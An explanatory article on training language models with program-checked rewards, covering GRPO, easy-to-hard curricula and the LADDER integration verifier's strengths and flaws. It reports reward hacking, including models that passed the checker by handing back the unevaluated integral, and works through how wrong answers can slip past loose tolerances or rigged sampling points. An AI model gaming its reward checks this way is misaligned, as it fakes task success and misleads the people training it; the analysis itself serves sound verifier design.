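# Training language models on problems a program can mark: numerical integration, unit tests and easy-to-hard curricula

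## What a verifiable reward is, and why training needs problems of the right difficulty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a computer program check whether the model's answers are right. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities that its parameters determine. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In RLVR, a program computes the score without human judgement, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code on test inputs. Researchers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to come by.

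Consider the problem of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes perhaps eight complete answers. The answers differ because the policy samples its tokens at random. Some use the formula, some make addition mistakes, and one may stop halfway. A program called the verifier extracts the final answer from each attempt, compares it with 5,050, and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. That number is the verifiable reward. The training algorithm then makes the attempts that scored 1 slightly more probable and the others slightly less. Nobody has to write out a model solution, because the policy learns from its own attempts and their scores.

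*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for the last training stage of a family of open models. It acknowledged that others had already trained models on checked mathematics answers and on the results of running code. The method spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) described a model whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% under rule-based rewards alone. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

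The older approach uses a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs during training. It can score a poem or a piece of advice, which have no answer key. But it only approximates what people like, and training pushes the policy toward whatever outputs it overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure.

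DeepSeek used both kinds of reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used rules to reward mathematics, code and logic because it had seen reward hacking of neural reward models in large training runs. For general requests, it trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by another language model instead of people. It then used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because more steps with them risked reward hacking. Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward for grade-school word problems, and got noisier and worse results than with the verifiable reward alone.

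### From marks to an update

A mark of 1 carries little information by itself. If the policy nearly always solves a problem, one more success is no reason to change anything. The training algorithm therefore needs a baseline, some estimate of how well the policy was going to do anyway. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind Tülu 3, trains an extra network to supply that estimate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again for R1, does without the extra network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

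$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

If one of eight attempts is correct, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.33$. The correct attempt gets $(1 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx +2.65$, and each of the seven wrong ones gets $(0 - 0.125)/0.33 \approx -0.38$. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The update then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt with weight 2.65 and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones with weight 0.38.

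The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so each attempt with the rarer outcome gets a larger weight. With seven attempts right and one wrong, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. With four of each, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. Over many problems the policy becomes, in the words of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others".

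The full GRPO objective has two further parts that restrain changes to the policy. One caps how far a single update can move it. The other, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from those of a reference copy of the model.

### Eight identical marks

If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in this case (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026), and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward within a group.

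*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a direct test. Training used only the 190 problems from a standard competition set that a small mathematics model either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, so the updates were dominated by the KL penalty, which only keeps the policy near its reference copy and carries no information about mathematics.

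How often this happens depends on the policy's success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success with probability $1 - (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a success; the other 92.3% are wasted. At 50%, 99.2% of groups are mixed, with at least one attempt of each kind. Larger groups help, at a price:

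| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 16 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question for DeepSeekMath and 16 for R1. Even 64 attempts are of little use on a problem that the policy solves once in 100,000 tries, because only about one group in 1,600 would contain a success. Problems that are too easy waste effort in the same way, since a policy that succeeds 99% of the time is as likely to produce a group with both successes and failures as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

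Mixed groups also differ in how useful they are. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives a ceiling on the reward-driven part of the update. This ceiling rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it is highest when half the attempts succeed. In the worked example, the absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8 when four attempts are correct and to about 5.3 when one is. A single success therefore gives about two-thirds of the maximum total, but leaves the policy only one attempt to imitate. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that the update is then noisy because there are no other successes to average over. If that one attempt reached the right answer through muddled reasoning, the reasoning also receives the advantage of +2.65.

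Problems with almost no successes are common in practice. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls them the dead zone, and reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a deliberately hard set of problems, even with 16 tries at each. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed had a strong negative correlation with performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This does not by itself show that the failed groups did harm, because a worse model fails more problems whatever the cause.

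*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to keep useless groups out of the updates, and their drawbacks. Engineers can sample more problems than they need and discard those whose attempts all get the same mark, but the policy has to write out every attempt first, so each training step takes more computation. They can also remove the trivial and hopeless problems in advance, but this selection becomes outdated as the policy changes. The paper proposes training a small estimator to predict difficulty before the policy makes any attempts. All of these methods leave out the problems that the policy never solves, so none of them gets it to solve those problems.

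### Starting where the policy sometimes succeeds

Training on hard problems alone therefore stalls unless the policy gets lucky, because the updates carry no signal until it sometimes succeeds, and it needs that signal to improve. A bottom-up curriculum is meant to avoid this by starting with problems the policy can already solve sometimes and moving up to ones it cannot. The easy problems produce mixed groups from the first step. If what the policy learns on them carries over, it begins to solve slightly harder problems occasionally, and those problems then provide a signal too.

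That argument needs evidence that practice on easy problems helps with hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, examined this with a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches running out from a centre, and asks for the path from the centre to a named tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, never found the path when the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each. They trained it on these graphs with a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and the reward stayed at zero throughout.

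Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three more elaborate methods, which also stayed at zero. Two of these give credit to individual steps of an attempt by measuring whether continuations from just after a step succeed more often than continuations from just before it. When no continuation ever succeeds, every step scores zero as well. For one of these methods, they had a stronger model write the continuations. This produced non-zero step scores about half the time, but the policy's outputs still degenerated into repeated characters. The third method rewards the policy for getting at least one success among several attempts, and it became unstable when the policy almost always failed. On small graphs of three branches and three nodes, where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time, every method worked.

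Changing the training data, without changing the algorithm, did work on the large graphs. When half the training set consisted of graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model also learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs, reaching about 85%. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs reached about 65% on the ten-by-ten task.

Adding much easier graphs to the mixture did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which works on a graph with two branches but not on one with ten. With five branches of two nodes, it could read the answer straight off the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model had learned only the easy half of the problems. An easy problem has to exercise the skill that the hard one needs, and it is difficult to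 know beforehand which ones do. Mixing all four sizes in equal parts avoided this difficulty, and the model learned every size. The problems did not have to be put in order, since the hard ones contributed nothing to training until the policy was good enough to solve one.

This result comes from one puzzle and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far it extends to mathematics or code. A stronger model would find the ten-by-ten graphs easy and get stuck on harder ones. But a model of any size has nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem get the same mark, and training has stalled in the same way elsewhere. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a small model trained only on hard integrals never exceeded 3% accuracy.

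### When checking is easier than solving

All of this requires a verifier, which is worth building when checking an answer is easier than producing it. This difference in difficulty is called the generator-verifier gap. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as one example. Filling in the grid can take an hour, while checking a full grid only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Adding two 900-digit numbers has practically no gap, since the obvious way to check the sum is to do it again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do, such as writing an essay, where checking every factual claim can take longer than the writing.

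*Mind the Gap* (2024) uses a similar phrase in a narrower, measurable sense, to mean how much a particular verifier can improve a particular model's answers by giving more weight to those it rates highly. This gap can be tiny even when a task is easy to check, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier. The looser sense, in which the gap is a property of the task, is the one that matters for choosing what to train on.

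People can also widen the gap by working in advance. Wei points out that a competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has the answer key, and a program becomes quick to check once someone has written good test cases. The need to solve each problem or write its tests first matters for a bottom-up curriculum, which may need thousands of new, easier problems without answer keys. A sudoku-style check tests the answer against the problem itself, so it covers new problems without extra human work.

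Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts, as when a spelling checker passes "I left it over their" because "their" is a word. A false negative is a correct attempt that the verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares answers character by character, has "1/2" in its key and marks "0.5" wrong. Which marks count as errors depends on what the designer wanted to reward. If the aim is sound reasoning as well as the right number, a correct answer at the end of a faulty derivation is also a false positive. In a group of eight with one accepted attempt, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 whether it was right or wrong. The damage over a whole training run depends largely on whether the policy can learn to repeat the accepted error.

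## How a numerical integrator marks an answer

Integration has a wide generator-verifier gap. The task is to find an antiderivative of a given function $f$, a formula $F$ whose derivative (rate of change) is $f$. For $2x$, one antiderivative is $x^2$. Harder cases can take several substitutions and some luck, but a computer can test a proposed formula in a fraction of a second. Simonds and Yoshiyama, of Tufa Labs, relied on this gap in LADDER, which takes integrals that a language model cannot solve and trains the model on easier variants of them.

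### Five short intervals

LADDER's verifier rests on the fundamental theorem of calculus. If $F$ is an antiderivative of $f$, then the change in $F$ between two points equals the integral of $f$ between them, which is the area under its graph, with area below the axis counting as negative:

$$F(b) - F(a) = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

The left side needs only the policy's formula and two numbers to put into it. A computer can approximate the right side from values of $f$ alone. Neither side requires the correct answer. The check then runs as follows:

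1. The policy writes its final formula between a pair of answer tags, in the notation of SymPy, an open-source computer algebra program, and leaves out the constant of integration.
2. The verifier draws five random points between −10 and 10 and centres an interval of length 0.1 on each.
3. On each interval it computes the change in $F$ and a numerical value $Q$ for the integral of $f$. The formula passes if $|F(b) - F(a) - Q| / |Q|$ is at most 0.01 on all five intervals.
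4. If a point lies near a singularity, where a function grows without bound, the verifier draws a replacement. It recognises singularities by rapid changes in value or by numbers too large for the computer to store.
5. If the check takes more than 2 seconds, the verifier starts again with new points. After three such retries it marks the answer as unverifiable.
6. Separate filters reject trivial outputs.

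Subtracting $F(a)$ from $F(b)$ cancels any added constant, so $x^2$ and $x^2 + 7$ get the same mark. Several short intervals are safer than one long one, because errors can cancel over a long interval. On an interval of length $2\pi$, an answer with a stray $\sin x$ would pass, since $\sin x$ has the same value at both ends.

Replacing points near singularities keeps correct answers from being marked wrong. For example, $-1/x$ is an antiderivative of $1/x^2$. Between −0.05 and 0.05 it changes by −40, but the area under $1/x^2$ is infinite, so the two cannot match.

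### How the computer finds the area

The verifier computes $Q$ by adaptive quadrature ("quadrature" is an old word for finding areas). A simple form uses Simpson's rule, which takes the height of the graph at the two ends and the middle of an interval, fits a parabola through the three points and returns the area under the parabola. The program applies the rule to the whole interval and to each half, then compares the first area with the sum of the other two. If they nearly agree, it accepts the sum, which is the finer estimate. If not, it repeats the procedure on each half, so it does most of its calculations where the function bends sharply.

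For $1/(1+x^2)$ between 0 and 1, one parabola gives 0.78333 and two give 0.78539. The exact value is $\pi/4 \approx 0.785398$. The program does not have that value, so it estimates its error as the difference between the two totals, about 0.002. The real error of the finer total is 0.000006. *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature* (Gonnet, 2010) shows that this estimate is 15 times too large when the function's fourth derivative is roughly constant, and describes the margin as a useful guard against bad estimates. It also notes that if the error estimates were exact, these routines would converge to the true integral of any function that has one. They fail only when the estimate is wrong, which can happen when a narrow spike falls between the sampled points and both totals miss it.

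Quadrature is accurate for ordinary functions on intervals as short as LADDER's. Approximating $1/(1+x^2)$ with a single parabola between 0.95 and 1.05 gives an integral that is off by about one part in five million, so the 1% tolerance is far looser than quadrature error requires. Simonds and Yoshiyama chose the tolerance by experiment to balance false positives against false negatives, and acknowledge that the verifier "may not be 100% accurate".

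### A wrong answer that passes one time in six

Take the function $x^2 + 1/(1+x^2)$. Its antiderivative is $x^3/3 + \arctan x$. Suppose the policy integrates the first term, forgets the second and answers $x^3/3$. On a short interval around a point $c$, the relative error of that answer is very nearly

$$\frac{1/(1+c^2)}{c^2 + 1/(1+c^2)} = \frac{1}{c^4 + c^2 + 1}$$

The missing term matters a great deal near zero and hardly at all further out:

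| Centre of interval | Change in $x^3/3$ | True integral | Relative error | Result at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1001 | 0.1501 | 33.3% | rejected |
| 2 | 0.4001 | 0.4201 | 4.8% | rejected |
| 3 | 0.9001 | 0.9101 | 1.1% | rejected |
| 4 | 1.6001 | 1.6060 | 0.37% | accepted |
| 10 | 10.0001 | 10.0011 | 0.01% | accepted |

The error falls below 1% once $c^4 + c^2 + 1$ exceeds 100, which happens at $|c| \approx 3.08$. About 69% of the points between −10 and 10 are farther from zero than that, so the wrong answer passes all five checks with probability $0.692^5$, or about 16%. Wrong answers pass more often when the function is steeper. For $x^{10} + \sin x$, an answer that omits the cosine term passes about 42% of the time.

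Within a GRPO group, the same mistake can then receive different marks. If all eight attempts answer $x^3/3$ and the verifier draws fresh points for each, there is about a 75% chance that at least one passes. The update then rewards that attempt and penalises others that gave the same wrong answer.

Tightening the tolerance is the most effective fix. At 0.0001, the wrong answer passes only where $|c|$ exceeds 9.97, and the chance that all five points land there is about one in ten trillion. Doubling the number of points to ten only lowers the chance that the answer passes from 16% to 2.5%. Sampling between −3 and 3 would also catch this mistake at every point, but other mistakes show up only further out.

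A tight tolerance can reject answers that contain rounded numbers. If a policy writes 0.577 for $1/\sqrt{3}$, its answer is off by 0.06%, so it passes at a tolerance of 1% and fails at 0.01%. That failure is a false negative unless the designer wanted exact formulas. For exact formulas and smooth functions, the arithmetic above gives little reason to stay at 1%.

Even a loose relative tolerance can reject a correct answer when the true integral is close to zero. Gonnet describes the same weakness in a quadrature routine from 1962, which divided its error estimate by the local value of the integral, so the ratio became very large wherever the function approached zero. In LADDER's check, the problem can arise with $e^{-x^2}$, whose antiderivative is a multiple of the standard function erf. Over an interval around $x = 8$, the area is positive but tiny, and ordinary computer arithmetic stores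 erf as exactly 1 at both ends. The computed change is therefore 0, and the relative error is 100%. Adding a small absolute tolerance would make the check accept the correct answer, but it would also accept wrong answers in the same region, so the remaining points would have to catch them.

### A correct answer that jumps

For $1/(2+\cos x)$, the standard textbook substitution leads to

$$F(x) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \arctan\!\left(\frac{\tan(x/2)}{\sqrt{3}}\right)$$

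The derivative of this formula is $1/(2+\cos x)$ wherever the formula is defined. But $\tan(x/2)$ jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity at every odd multiple of $\pi$, so $F$ drops by $2\pi/\sqrt{3}$, about 3.63, at each of those points. The function being integrated, however, varies smoothly between 1/3 and 1.

Four of these jumps lie between −10 and 10, at $\pm\pi$ and $\pm 3\pi$. An interval of length 0.1 contains a jump if its centre is within 0.05 of one, so each random point has a 2% chance of hitting a jump, and the chance that at least one of five points does is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 10%. On such an interval the true integral is about 0.1 while $F$ changes by about −3.5, so the verifier rejects the answer unless it detects the jump and draws another point.

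It will notice only if it looks for rapid changes in the policy's formula as well as in the original function. Doing so has a drawback, because a verifier that avoids every jump in the answer will also accept answers with arbitrary steps added to them. And the jumps are not always harmless. Between 0 and $2\pi$ the textbook formula changes by 0, while the area under the curve is 3.63. Someone who wants a formula that works across the whole line could fairly call the answer wrong. A continuous one exists:

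$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{3}} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \arctan\!\left(\frac{\sin x}{2 + \sqrt{3} + \cos x}\right)$$

This version passes LADDER's check at every point. A policy trained on enough such integrals would have a slight incentive to prefer it.

### A function with half its domain missing

An antiderivative of $\ln x$ is $x \ln x - x$. In real arithmetic, both formulas are undefined for negative $x$, which makes up half the range from −10 to 10. All five points are positive only once in 32 tries on average, so a verifier that counted undefined values as failures would reject the correct answer about 97% of the time.

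Drawing replacements solves the problem if the verifier treats an undefined value like a singularity and keeps drawing until it has five usable points, which takes about ten draws on average. With a cap on retries, this could still fail. A verifier that discarded all five points whenever one was undefined, and stopped after three retries, would fail to confirm the correct answer 88% of the time. Complex arithmetic also solves the problem, because it gives the logarithm of a negative number a value, and the two sides of the comparison then agree on the negative half as well.

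The rule for replacing points needs care because the policy writes one of the two formulas. If the verifier draws a new point whenever the proposed answer is undefined, then for the earlier function $x^2 + 1/(1+x^2)$ a policy could submit $x^3/3 + 10^{-9}\ln(x - 3.1)$. The extra term is negligible, but in real arithmetic it makes the answer undefined for all $x \le 3.1$. All five points would then lie where the missing arctangent no longer matters, and an answer that passed 16% of the time would always pass. This is a constructed example, and LADDER's policy may never have produced anything like it. It is safer to replace a point only when the original function is undefined there, and to reject answers that are undefined where the function is defined. In real arithmetic, this rule rejects $\ln x$ as an antiderivative of $1/x$, because $1/x$ is defined for negative $x$ and $\ln x$ is not,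 but it accepts the textbook form $\ln|x|$.

### Handing the question back as the answer

In early runs, Simonds and Yoshiyama did see their models exploit the verifier in a simpler way, by submitting trivial answers such as the integral sign itself. Asked for the integral of $x^2$, a model could reply with "the integral of $x^2$", which is a valid formula in SymPy notation. A verifier that evaluates this reply numerically compares the integral with itself, so this kind of reply passes on every interval and for every problem.

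Copying the question is a false positive that the policy can learn to exploit. Omitting the arctangent earns a reward only for certain functions, and only when the test points happen to fall far out. Copying the question works every time and requires no calculus, so reinforcement learning can reinforce it quickly. A tighter tolerance doesn't help, because the two sides agree exactly and the fault is in the reply's form.

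LADDER's filters therefore reject such outputs. These filters have to be specific, because one that rejected every answer identical to the function in the question would fail the correct answer for $e^x$, which is its own antiderivative. STACK, software that marks students' mathematics, has a similar problem in its *Calculus answer tests*, according to its documentation. A test for students who integrated instead of differentiating cannot tell the two apart for $e^x$. Accepting only formulas built from an approved list of functions would be more robust than listing forbidden tricks, because an unevaluated integral would not be on the approved list.

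### Differentiating the answer

A verifier can also differentiate the proposed formula and compare the result with the original function. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, marked answers this way when they trained a neural network to integrate. They note that differentiation, unlike integration, is always possible and extremely fast, even for very large expressions. For differential equations, where the answer is a function that satisfies a condition on its own derivatives, they checked the proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

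Once the computer has the derivative, it can evaluate it at random points. The derivative of $x^3/3$ is $x^2$, and its relative error at a point $x$ is again $1/(x^4 + x^2 + 1)$, so this check does not by itself catch the missing arctangent. But there is no quadrature error to allow for, so the tolerance can be as tight as the computer's arithmetic permits. With a tolerance of one part in $10^8$, the verifier would reject $x^3/3$ at every point between −10 and 10.

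*Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) shows the same type of mistake in a system where a language model proposes answers and a computer algebra program checks them. For the integral of $x^7\cos(x^4)$, the model proposed $\tfrac{1}{4}x^4\sin(x^4)$ and left out the term $\tfrac{1}{4}\cos(x^4)$. The missing term shrinks relative to the rest of the answer roughly as $1/x^4$, so a check with a 1% tolerance would miss the error at most points beyond $|x| = 4$. An exact comparison catches it because the derivative of the proposed answer has an extra term, $x^3\sin(x^4)$.

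Differentiation removes the false negatives for the jumping antiderivative of $1/(2+\cos x)$, because the derivative is correct everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point almost never lands exactly on one. For the same reason, the check cannot detect steps. It would accept $x^3/3$ plus a function that equals 0 left of the origin and 1,000 right of it as an antiderivative of $x^2$. LADDER's intervals would catch that step only if one of them straddled the origin. The logarithm remains a problem if the random points include negative values of $x$, because the derivative of $x\ln x - x$ is $\ln x$, which also has no real value there.

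### Proving that two formulas are equal

Comparing two formulas at random points can show that they differ, but it can't prove that they are the same, however many points agree. A computer algebra program can attempt a proof by subtracting the original function from the derivative of the answer and simplifying the result. If the result simplifies to 0 and the simplification steps were valid, the answer is right. For example, the derivative of $x\ln x - x$ is $\ln x + 1 - 1$, and subtracting the original function, $\ln x$, leaves 0.

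Other cases are less direct. Differentiating the textbook antiderivative of $1/(2+\cos x)$ gives

$$\frac{\sec^2(x/2)}{3 + \tan^2(x/2)}$$

This equals $1/(2+\cos x)$, but the program has to find the half-angle identity that connects them. *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems* (2021) used this kind of check on formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. The commercial program Maple simplified the difference or the quotient of each formula's two sides, using its stored relations between functions. The researchers found by trial and error that Maple succeeded much more often if they first rewrote the expressions in particular forms.

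Such work cannot make the method complete. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a broad class, whether it equals zero everywhere. The class contains expressions built from $x$, rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\ln 2$ by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition with the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Any symbolic verifier that covers this class and never makes a mistake must therefore fail to decide some cases. The theorem does not imply that these cases include the integrals in a calculus course, and complete algorithms exist for some narrower classes, such as polynomials.

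In practice, the checker runs out of time long before the theorem matters. *Computer algebra independent integration tests*, a large comparison of integration software, allows three minutes to verify each antiderivative and warns that one it could not verify may still be correct. If a training run counted these cases as wrong, it would penalise correct answers that are hard to simplify. Sampling tends to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Belyy and colleagues run both a derivative check and a numerical check before accepting an answer, on a test set of about 1,500 hard integrals.

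### The case for numerical checking

One reason Simonds and Yoshiyama give for choosing a numerical verifier is that many problems beyond integration can be verified numerically but have no symbolic solver. This conflates solvers with verifiers. A solver has to find the answer, whereas a verifier only tests an answer the policy has already found, so a symbolic verifier can work where symbolic solvers fail.

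An antiderivative is often much easier to check than to find. Lample and Charton created test problems by differentiating random formulas, so every problem had a known antiderivative. SymPy could integrate only 30% of them. On a sample of 500, the 2019 versions of Matlab and Maple managed 65.2% and 67.4%, and Mathematica reached 84.0% with 30 seconds per problem. A program can differentiate any of these antiderivatives in an instant. *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) found that SymPy's rule-based integrator failed even on $x\cosh x$. Its antiderivative is $x\sinh x - \cosh x$, and one use of the product rule confirms this. The lack of a reliable symbolic solver therefore did not prevent a symbolic check on the problems LADDER trained on.

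The argument is stronger for problems whose answer is a number. Belyy and colleagues include the integral of $x^2\ln(1+x)$ from 0 to 1, which is $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 - \tfrac{5}{18}$, or about 0.1843. Differentiating the answer can't check it, because the derivative of any number is 0. A symbolic check would have to work out the integral again, whereas quadrature uses values of the function. Their example of a wrong answer, $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 - \tfrac{5}{9}$, is about −0.32, so quadrature rejects it. However, a 1% tolerance would accept any number between about 0.1825 and 0.1861, so a policy could earn the reward with a rough estimate. To prevent this, the verifier would have to require many more digits or an exact expression.

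It is reasonable to want a numerical verifier that also works on such problems. But for antiderivatives, differentiating the answer and comparing its values with the integrand's at a tight tolerance would have been faster and stricter than LADDER's interval-based check.

### Marking integrals that nobody has solved

Some training sets make answers easier to check by generating the answer first. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes up a function $f$, differentiates it and has the policy integrate the result. The program then only has to check whether the policy's output corresponds to $f$. But this works only for problems the program has generated itself, which are not typical of integrals in general. Lample and Charton found that differentiating random formulas produces long questions with short answers. A network trained only on such problems solved 99.7%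 of new ones of the same kind, but only 27.5% of problems made by choosing a function and integrating it with SymPy. It failed on functions as simple as $x^5\sin x$.

*ReSyn* (2026) proposes pairing each question with a verifier instead of a reference answer, and notes that one verifier can serve many problems. LADDER's integrator is such a verifier. It needs only the function to integrate and the proposed antiderivative, so the function can come from a textbook, an old examination or the policy itself. It does not guarantee that a new problem has a solution. The integral of $e^{x^2}$ has no formula in terms of the usual functions, so every honest attempt at it scores 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. For every integral that does have such a formula, the program can mark answers as soon as the question is written. A language model can therefore produce thousands of easier integrals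 for its own training without anyone solving them first.

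## Training on easier integrals: the LADDER experiments

Simonds and Yoshiyama first asked the model for easier versions of an integral, but it kept producing the same few patterns. The model learns little from near-copies, so they developed a longer procedure for generating variants, which are new problems made by altering a given one.

The model first writes a library of transformations, grouped by their effect on difficulty. Lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator usually makes an integral easier, while nesting one function inside another makes it harder. For each integral, the procedure adds three to five randomly chosen transformations to the prompt as suggestions. The model then writes ten variants at once, because smaller batches were more repetitive and larger ones were of lower quality. The procedure also varies the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses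 tokens, between 0.8 and 1.4. Some prompts include instructions to think like Euler and focus on series, or like Gauss and look for patterns.

Each variant can go through the same procedure again, which produces a tree of problems up to three levels deep. Simonds and Yoshiyama give this example of a path from an original problem down to a third-level variant:

$$\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{x^2}{x^4+1} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{x^2+1} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{x^2}$$

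The problems are supposed to get easier from left to right, but they don't. The first denominator equals $(x^2+1)^2$, so the original fraction cancels to $1/(x^2+1)$, which is also the second-level variant. Its antiderivative is $\arctan x$. The first-level variant is the hardest of the four, with the antiderivative

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt2}\ln\frac{x^2-\sqrt2\,x+1}{x^2+\sqrt2\,x+1} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\Big(\arctan(\sqrt2\,x+1)+\arctan(\sqrt2\,x-1)\Big)$$

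Only the last problem, whose answer is $-1/x$, is clearly easier than the original.

Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that they had little control over difficulty, because a small change to a coefficient can turn a simple integral into a hard one. In the original problem above, changing the 2 in the denominator to a 1 stops the fraction from cancelling. In their experiments with a Llama model, about 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable, and many more were substantially harder than their parents. "Effectively unsolvable" means that a symbolic integration program needed more than five seconds. Such programs fail on many integrals with known antiderivatives, so some of the 8% may have had reasonable answers.

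The hard variants wasted computation but did little other harm, because the policy learns nothing about integration from a group of attempts that all fail. The method therefore doesn't need every variant to be easier than its parent, as long as the policy can solve enough of them.

### From 1% to 82%

The first experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could solve and the Llama model could not. About half came from university textbooks, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. They randomly chose 10 problems for training and kept the other 100 for testing, then used the variant procedure to turn the 10 into about 5,000.

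They then trained the Llama model twice with identical settings, once on the variants alone and once on the 10 original problems alone. The results on the 100 test problems were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 1% |
| Untrained, at least one success in ten attempts | 2% |
| Trained on the 10 original problems | never above 3%, then 0% within 30 steps |
| Trained on about 5,000 variants | 82% |

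Training on the variants raised accuracy quickly over the first 250 steps, after which it levelled off.

The starting score of 1% is low by design, since the test set contains only problems the Llama model had failed. An ordinary set of textbook integrals would include many it could already solve, leaving less room for improvement. The researchers also removed the hardest problems by keeping only those GPT-4o could solve. The increase from 1% to 82% is still large, but it applies to this selected range of difficulty.

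Leakage from the training set explains few of the 82 correct answers. Simonds and Yoshiyama found five exact matches between the variants and the test set, which could account for five at most. Exact matching misses near-copies, however, such as the same integral with a different constant in front.

It is less clear how far the skill extends beyond this pool of problems. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) reviews earlier neural networks for integration and reports that some scored almost perfectly on their test sets but failed after small changes to problems they had solved. These networks also regularly failed to integrate the sum of two expressions that they could integrate separately. Simonds and Yoshiyama do not report such a test.

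### How much was syntax?

The verifier accepts an answer only if it is inside the right tags and in SymPy notation. An untrained model that finds the right antiderivative but writes it as ordinary mathematical text scores 0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the answer format, which very easy integrals would teach just as well as hard ones.

Other experiments show that this can happen. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that many base models, which have had no training in following instructions, cannot at first reliably put an answer in a required format. Rewarding these models for the format penalised correct answers in the wrong form, discouraged exploration and lowered final performance.

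Simonds and Yoshiyama do not report how many of the untrained model's failures were correct answers in the wrong notation. But accuracy kept rising as they added variants, with smaller gains beyond about 6,000. The model should need far fewer problems than that to learn a pair of tags and a notation, so the later gains probably came from better integration. Converting the untrained model's answers to SymPy by hand before marking them would have shown how much of the first jump came from syntax. Training on trivial integrals alone would have been another useful control.

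### Ten problems against five thousand

Simonds and Yoshiyama attribute the failure of the run without variants to its lack of a gradient of difficulty. However, that run used harder problems than the successful one and only 1/500 as many. A model can overfit to ten problems even if they are easy. To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers would have needed a third run on thousands of integrals as hard as the original ten.

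Such a run would probably also have struggled, since few GRPO groups contain a success when the policy solves 1% of its problems. Prakash and Buvanesh come closer to the missing control. A program generated their graph puzzles and could supply plenty of hard ones, yet training on those alone still failed. This supports the explanation based on difficulty, although their task was graph search, not integration.

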